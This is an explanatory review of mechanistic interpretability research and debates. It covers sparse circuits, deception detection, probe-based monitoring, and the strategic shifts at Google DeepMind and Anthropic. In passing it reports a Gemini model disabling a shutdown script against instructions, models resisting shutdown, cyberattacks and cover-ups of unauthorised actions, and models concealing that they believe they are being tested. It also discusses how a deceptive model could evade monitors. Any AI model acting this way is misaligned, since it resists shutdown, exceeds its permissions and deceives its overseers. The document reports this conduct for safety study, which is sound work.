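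In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, applies an especially strict standard to very small models. An explanation counts only if it lets researchers estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without running examples. For full understanding, the explanation must also be compact, not a list of every case. One of ARC's networks has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers worked out from the parameters that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to its measured error rate.

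The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also tried hard to fully understand a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but they failed. They could say roughly what 5 of the model's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others had too many strong connections to analyse in the same way.

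### Training a model to be readable

One way to deal with tangled connections is to train models with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models trained this way to be easier to understand. Each neuron in an ordinary, or dense, model connects to thousands of others, but according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections.

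Researchers trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. It began by keeping all the weights and usually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

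Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their pruning program put an on-off switch on every neuron and on every channel that carries information between layers. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average value. The program adjusted the switches to leave as few parts on as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

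The circuits that remained were sufficient to do the tasks with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, since removing only the circuits severely impaired performance. On average, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

The circuits did not pass causal scrubbing. In early results, the requirement for parts outside the circuit was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and the circuits met the activation-swapping requirement on only some tasks.

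### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello` it should predict `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. An early layer reads the opening mark and computes two numbers. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is the quote type, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
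2. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) gives each earlier token a score. The score depends mostly on the quote detector, so the opening mark scores highest.
3. The head copies the quote type from the high-scoring token to the last token of the text.
4. A positive number there makes the model predict `")`, and a negative one makes it predict `')`.

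A made-up example shows why the copying works. A head weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to its score. If the opening mark scores 6 and ten other tokens score 0, the mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or 98% of the weight. A quote type of +1 is therefore copied as about +0.98, and −1 as about −0.98, so the two are still easy to tell apart.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the open brackets, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, the model gets both a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens (average 0.2) and a flat list with one in ten (average 0.1) right.

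This method should fail in two situations. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the list looks flat. If a comment above a flat list contains a stray open bracket, the average rises and the list may look nested. Gao and colleagues tested both situations, and the model made both mistakes. It failed on long lists even without pruning.

This is good evidence for Gao's claim that people who know how something works can predict when it will stop working. A tester who didn't know the mechanism would have had little reason to put a stray bracket in a comment. But the explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks, because the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant.

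### Size and cost

Gao measures progress against a well-known circuit from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the keys to", the model should predict "Ana". According to Gao, that circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and doesn't explain the model's neurons. Gao says the sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand such a circuit in a day.

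The comparison is unfairly favorable to the new method because Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, while Gao's team trained new models to have small circuits. Gao acknowledges this, but guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without making it larger also gave smaller circuits, but worse predictions. Most of these results come from models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. The researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large commercial models have billions or trillions of weights.

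Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware, because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect the gap to close, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

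So companies cannot simply replace their models with readable ones. Gao and colleagues suggest two other uses. One is to build a series of readable models up to GPT-3's ability, find which circuits recur, and look for the same patterns in the largest models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early trial, they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar trial on another task had a weaker effect. They hope that a bridged model covering only a narrow subject, such as deception, would be practical to train.

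Deception may be much harder to trace than punctuation. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's announcement, pointed out that the circuits for a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, no method of complete reverse-engineering would have much promise.

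### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But Drori found that pruning can produce circuits that the original model doesn't use.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible version of the task using "he" and "she". There was no reason for the original model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning had apparently built one from parts that did other things.

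Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right rule is to match the pronoun to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a wrong rule, choosing the opposite gender from the second name, worked just as well. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using something like the right rule, but pruning often found a circuit that used the wrong one.

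Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. The results still show that a small circuit with a good score can be misleading, so the correct predictions about brackets are more valuable than the score. A commenter who had seen similar problems in related work proposed a harder test, in which an adversary restores whichever removed parts do the most damage. This would expose circuits that work only because interfering parts were removed.

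Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They sampled single nonzero weights and asked a language model to write a short rule for when each one matters, such as "on the Python words *import* and *from*". To test a rule, they removed the weight and then restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They counted only weights whose rules held up reliably on new text:

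| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have simple roles that the test missed, because most of the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. But even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

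Sparse activations, like sparse weights, can make a model readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use that description to judge whether the neuron would be active on new text. The judgments were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For 14 of the 15 predictions they examined, a circuit of at most 50 neurons (the median was 12) gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. They tested only five-layer models trained on children's stories.

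Dense models may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Can a person understand a whole model?

One commenter under Gao's essay objects that complete understanding is either impossible or not really complete, and considers three versions of the goal.

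In the most demanding version of complete reverse-engineering, a person can answer any question about a model without delegating to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and nobody can hold it all in mind. In the next version, the person has plenty of time to look up the details relevant to each question. But to be sure of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing about the whole model.

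In the last version, supporters want only answers that are much more reliable than those from partial methods. The commenter sees practical obstacles to this, such as "self-repair": when researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, so the removed one looks less important than it was. The commenter also asks why supporters call the goal ambitious if that is all they want, since people who settle for partial understanding want the same thing.

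The objection to the first version seems right. Nobody holds all the code of a large program in mind either, but programmers can understand it piece by piece because good code limits how the pieces affect one another. Sparse training is meant to give models the same property. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check each one for interference. For the bracket circuit, including the parts that the researchers left out, the number is 1,500. The second version of the goal may therefore be achievable for very simple behaviours, but it quickly gets harder as behaviours become more complex.

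Another commenter replies to the charge that the weaker goal is nothing new. Many partial methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then change the model until the signal goes away. This limits their usefulness because, as with Amodei's scans, the changes may leave the behaviour in place but make it undetectable to the tool. The commenter thinks ambitious work could ultimately be more useful. Developers who understood a fault could correct its cause instead of suppressing the signal, and their tools might also be more reliable under the same amount of training pressure.

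This second advantage is plausible because a probe looks for one pattern, so a model can pass by representing the same information in another way. An explanation of the whole computation would be harder to evade, because anything the model hid would show up as behaviour that the explanation didn't account for. But neither commenter cites an experiment, and the advantage depends on the explanation being nearly complete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it covers. The remaining fifth or more may be enough for a model to hide something.

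The first commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and wants it to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems. The disagreement is therefore more about whether "full understanding" is a sensible name for the goal of this work than about whether anyone should do it.

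## The case for partial understanding put to use

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. He co-wrote the 2021 paper on transformer circuits with Amodei and Olah and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In May 2025, the month after Amodei's essay appeared, he explained in a personal capacity why he had changed his mind. He argued that neither interpretability nor testing is on course to provide reliable safeguards for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He still thought interpretability was worth the investment, but as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

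### Why internals can mislead too

The argument Nanda had given up starts, like Amodei's, from the premise that tests are weak at detecting deceit. On this argument, faking its computations would be much harder for a model than faking its answers, so developers have to look at the computations. Nanda agrees that testing has deep flaws, but he objects that people who argue this way don't ask whether interpretability has equally deep flaws.

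Nanda doubts that interpretability can provide "high reliability", which he tentatively takes to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He finds it implausible that anyone could be that sure about how a complex system will behave in unpredictable situations. The tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers can misread the parts they find because they have no known correct answers to check against. Most of their best results come from toy models or old ones. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations so that its developers' particular tools cannot read them.

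How useful partial understanding is depends largely on where in a model deception would be. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure that researchers can read, plus a long tail of odd rules, special cases and partly learned patterns. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, in which case partial understanding could be very useful. But nobody can check this guess without reading the tail.

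Nanda is also unsure about his forecast, which is about research by people. He doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model contains a mechanism for deceiving them. Their method detects the mechanism in half of the models that have one and raises a false alarm on 1% of those that don't. If the method finds something, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 85%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, they would need a method that detects more than 99% of such mechanisms.

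These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet supply real ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that measuring a detector's reliability requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that researchers lack such examples and would face several obstacles in collecting them. Researchers can train a model to lie and test the detector on it, but the detector may still miss a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

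A commenter on Nanda's argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem by running only that part and leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than the current one. With today's tools, something could still be hidden in the "understood" part, because a feature's exact strength can carry information that its label leaves out. He mainly doubted that anyone could get close to 99.9%.

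### Layers of defence

If no method is reliable enough alone, developers can combine several. Nanda distinguishes evaluation, which happens before release and can be slow and resource-intensive, from monitoring, which runs whenever people use the model and so must use few resources. Probes suit monitoring because they add very little computation. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. A probe could check every message and trigger a more resource-intensive check, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought, only when it detects something suspicious.

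Nanda also argues that a method with many blind spots is still useful if other methods have different ones. Suppose a probe and a reader of the chain of thought each catch 90% of bad actions, and their misses are unrelated. If both check everything and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 99%. If the reader checks only what the probe has flagged, they catch 81%, which is worse than either alone. Developers who want to use the reader only on flagged actions therefore need a very sensitive probe, and have to accept more false alarms for the reader to sort out. A probe that caught 99% would bring the total to 89%.

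The assumption that the two checks fail independently is least safe against deception, because a model trying to avoid detection would look for actions that get past both.

Interpretability can also improve the other layers. Developers might use a steering vector to make a model treat a test as real, or study its internals for possible explanations of strange behavior and then check those explanations by other means. Even so, Nanda said in 2025 that interpretability was probably not his first choice for the systems he expects to arrive first, which would be dangerous but not yet superintelligent. He thought that monitoring chains of thought was an easier way to make progress.

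### Google DeepMind changes direction

Seven months later, Nanda's team applied similar reasoning to its own work. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and seven colleagues announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work directly on safety problems. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, since they had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

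The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It gave several technical reasons for expecting more difficulty:

- **Agents and long reasoning.** It is easier to explain how a model chooses one token than what an agent does over thousands. Each token depends on the earlier ones, on what the agent's tools returned, and on chance, because the program usually picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Many methods calculate how a small change in an activation would change the output, and a random pick interrupts that calculation.
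- **Approximation error.** Sparse autoencoders do not rebuild a model's activations exactly, and the team sees no sign that the error will go away. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the error contains more than noise.
- **Self-repair.** If a component contributes 10 units to an output and others make up 7 when researchers remove it, the output falls by only 3.

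The team also saw no sign that models built to be readable would become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones. But it had more to study than before, because models had begun to do things that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.

Google DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. But it argues that the next researcher choosing a project would probably do more good by working on a safety problem in a current model. The argument is stronger for someone who wants results within about ten years. The team does, partly because it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence is only two to five years away. But it thinks frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale.

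### Proxy tasks

The feedback comes from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. The team calls this goal a North Star. Researchers should choose a task only if success would convince them they had made progress towards the goal.

For example, in a project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. A very capable model might detect these hints and learn to behave well only when they are present. As a proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They could not change the data, but had to stop the model from learning the cue. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for the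 unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

The team came to value such tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For months it improved the autoencoders' scores for rebuilding activations without finding out what they were useful for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that he didn't learn much in the first half of that year, and that asking what the technique could do was far more productive.

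A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to the explicit thought "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test set full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could stop serving their goal, and to change the task when it does.

### The simplest method first

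Another of the team's rules is to try easy methods before hard ones. Researchers should begin with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more elaborate only if these fail. In the team's leading example, Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector built from just one pair of prompts, which made a model act less as if it were being tested.

The team followed the same rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a set of maths problems at a command line and had to request each new one. Partway through the set, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

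Studying the internals of such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers read its chain of thought. The model appeared confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes worked on the problems instead. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

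The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in this model. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a model that resisted for some other reason might also obey a clear enough order. The result also does not carry over to every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could not examine those models' internals because OpenAI has not released them.

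A team that specialises in model internals therefore solved its problem without using them. Its members used to think white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, but they now think either kind can mislead and that rigour comes from testing hypotheses in several ways.

### Anthropic's update

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey describes the team's old aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

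Part of the reason is that there is now much more bad behaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly. According to Lindsey, these investigations often need to establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. Interpretability is well suited to answering such questions. He also wants it to help predict how future training will affect a model's behaviour.

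The other main reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Nanda considered this kind of monitoring the easier win in 2025. If it gets weaker, developers will need monitors that use the models' internals sooner, whether or not those are reliable by then.

One of Anthropic's newer tools for this is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases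 in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages, over many positions in a text, how small changes in activations affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the result as preliminary.

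The team is keeping some basic research, which Lindsey calls the "basic science of model cognition and generalization". Generalisation here means how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Some of this work describes models at higher levels of abstraction, whereas Olah had argued for starting with the smallest parts.

Anthropic was still publishing work on small parts shortly before the announcement. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer model, hoping to eventually read networks like computer programs. They looked at connections that superposition creates between unrelated features. These can be strong even when the two features are never active together, so a researcher who reads the parameters directly may see a mechanism that the model does not use.

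### What the changes of course show

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have two of the best-known teams in this field, with access to large models that most researchers lack. Both tried to understand networks completely, then decided their time was better spent on other work. That is a good reason to doubt that complete understanding is close. Anyone relying on it to arrive before much more powerful models do has to explain why both teams changed direction.

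But the two teams' conclusions are not independent. Google DeepMind used work by Lindsey's team as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of its essay. The teams' reasons also differ. Google DeepMind emphasises technical obstacles and slow progress, while Anthropic's reasons given above concern what safety work needs now. A company might move researchers from a promising long-term project to an urgent short-term one without losing faith in the long-term one. Companies also have their own models to release and incidents to explain, though Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google.

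The changes also don't show that partial understanding will be enough, and Nanda himself does not expect it to provide high reliability. Not all specialists have become more pessimistic, however. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared.

### Do proxy tasks reward the wrong work?

Some critics think the new approach will make important discoveries less likely. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay argued that curiosity drives many scientific breakthroughs, and that nobody can say in advance how the most important ones will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, least of all before they had them. A researcher who considers only projects likely to prove useful within ten years would tend to avoid such work. Another commenter replied that the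 vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

Google DeepMind concedes that the objection might be right, and members of its team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It thinks researchers do too much of this research because they enjoy it, though it does not want to abolish it. It suggests that they follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm what they have found, and usually move on if they cannot find one.

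That limit would have endangered at least one project the team admires. Researchers working with Lindsey asked what the "assistant" character that a chatbot plays is. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. That gave them their first practical question, which was whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind responds that Lindsey's team is likely to stumble on something interesting because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. It thinks most researchers have neither advantage and should set themselves stricter limits.

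Another critic worries that researchers will meet their targets without understanding anything. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting, but proxy tasks score both on the same result, so researchers will keep the methods that improve the score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder. It can help an auditor, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the model writing the description may add things the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their case studies with independent methods.

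Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. They can also use their explanation to make a prediction and check whether it comes true.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin put a partial understanding to use when they studied how training a model to reason changes it. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its last step. Given the word "Wait", the base model could reconsider fairly well by itself. The researchers therefore guessed that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model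 only to signal when to reconsider. At those points, they used a steering vector to make the base model reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

This answers the charge that proxy tasks have nothing to do with understanding, since the experiment would probably have failed if the explanation had been badly wrong. It doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives, because researchers can still choose tasks that reward only a better score. By the same standard, Gao and colleagues demonstrated understanding when they used their bracket circuit to predict which Python code would fool their model. Google DeepMind would want more evidence that the result matters for safety, because it thinks very small models differ too much from the most capable ones for their quirks to be a reliable guide.

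## The case that reading internals will not work

Google DeepMind and Anthropic narrowed their aims but kept looking inside models. Some critics also worry about opaque models but want researchers to largely give up on trying to understand them part by part.

The fullest statement of this view is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott agree with Amodei that an "MRI for AI" would be useful. But they don't think researchers can build one by tracing neurons and circuits, and they blame the field's disappointments on a mistaken idea of what a model is. Hendrycks wants researchers to study models' internals at a higher level.

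### Models as complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott class large models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts and many weak connections between them. Such a system does things that a few of the same parts would not. Scientists who study complex systems rarely start with the smallest parts. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each air molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

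People cannot fully explain their own decisions. A driver who chose one parking space over the one next to it often can't say why, because too many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott think models are now about as complex as human minds, and that researchers only assume their reasoning follows steps a person could grasp. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which is favorable to mechanistic interpretability, also describes this assumption as a guiding belief of the field, and adds that researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

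These comparisons are a good reason to start at a high level, but a weaker reason to stay there. Biologists study whole animals and organs, yet much of modern medicine depends on knowing what particular molecules do. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can read every activation in a network exactly, change one number, and rerun the experiment on an identical copy, while neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's cells.

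This advantage solves the problem of measurement, which is a large part of what makes neuroscience slow, but not the problem of interpretation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it the paradox of the field that researchers know networks completely at the lowest level and still cannot easily use this knowledge to predict and control them.

### Ten years of results

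Hendrycks and Hiscott also base part of their case on the track record of interpretability research. When researchers generated images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, some neurons seemed to detect things like whiskers, but many of them also responded to unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, looked convincing until a 2020 paper reported that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.

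Hendrycks and Hiscott also give an example from a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one specific task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent" and want funders to scale it down.

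That verdict is too harsh for interpretability as a whole. Saliency maps were never meant to reverse-engineer a model, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. Potts lists several practical benefits of interpretability, including that the discovery of induction heads helped engineers design better architectures of another kind. The verdict is fairer for safety. Potts, who supports interpretability, wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, nobody used circuits to find or fix the problem, as far as the public knows. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions.

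Supporters now cite some more recent work, including the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues used to predict their model's mistakes. But that model was tiny, and the July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still finds a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems.

Potts also points out that most researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. This is a reason to be cautious about dismissing a field, but one example is little evidence of how often dismissed fields recover.

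### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably cannot capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a text that short were enough, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

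Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument earlier, and in more detail, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Any handful of rules leaves out many others that would help a player, and authors have largely failed to distil Go into books.

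Lillicrap and Kording expect a model with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of what it learns comes from a world full of arbitrary facts. No general principle would let anyone work out, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. They recommend studying how networks learn instead, because the code that trains a network can be under 100 lines long.

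A person reading one parameter a second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion parameters. So nobody can read a whole large model, and a faithful summary of everything it does would probably be far too long to read as well.

Even if a complete description of a model would be long, some questions about it may have short answers. A list of a billion random digits has no summary shorter than itself, but a computer can quickly count the sevens in it and give the result on one line. Similarly, an engineer might learn whether a model distinguishes tests from real use without learning what it knows about balloons.

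Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that shorter explanations leave out edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A mathematical result supports part of this. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), a "Complexity Gap Theorem" shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs, though these need not be the dangerous ones. A short explanation can also reveal edge cases. Gao and colleagues explained in a few sentences how their model averages brackets, and this explanation led them to two unusual kinds of input on which the model failed.

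The harder problem is knowing what to look for. Counting the sevens in a list of digits is a precise task, but nobody can yet state "Is this model deceptive?" as a precise question about a trillion parameters. It would also be hard to justify concluding that a model is not deceptive, because the absence of deception is harder to show than its presence.

AI agents could do much of the reading. At a million parameters a second, a computer would get through a trillion parameters in under 12 days. But people would then have to rely on the agents' reports, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that parts of such reports may be invented. People would have to check the reports instead of reading the model themselves, which is easier when a report makes predictions they can test.

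### Is running the model the quickest way to find out?

Another argument for the critics' conclusion uses computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result faster than by carrying out every step. Peter Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that an advanced AI in a complicated environment will plausibly be such a process. In that case, the most efficient way to learn what it will do is to run it in exactly that environment.

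Park adds that complete knowledge of a model would not be enough, because its behaviour also depends on situations that its developers have not seen. He compares this with evolution, which selected animals for leaving descendants but gave them a drive for sex. Birth control lets people satisfy that drive without leaving descendants. Biologists learned this almost entirely from behaviour, and still know very little about which genes produce the drive.

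Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion from simple systems in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* In one experiment, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules, and a program randomly changes which cells follow which rule until the pattern dies out after exactly 50 steps. A person can solve this by placing a single cell with the second rule in the right spot. The program usually misses that solution and finds a complicated arrangement that happens to work. Wolfram therefore doesn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, though he expects people to understand limited pockets of it.

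His grids are very different from language models, and some small transformers contain mechanisms that people can follow, such as the one for modular addition. Even if large models are irreducible, people may still be able to predict the things they care about.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata, the systems in which Wolfram studied irreducibility. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the detail, and looked for a rule that correctly predicted the blocks.

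Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if an observer divides the row into blocks of three cells and records only whether each block is entirely black, the blocks follow a very simple rule. A block is entirely black only if it and both its neighbours were entirely black three steps earlier. A stretch of nine black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and disappears after 15 steps. The observer can predict this without following the individual cells.

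Israeli and Goldenfeld found such simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. However, only one of the 256, rule 110, was known to be irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it, that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start, was trivial. Their result shows that irreducibility does not rule out prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictable facts are useful.

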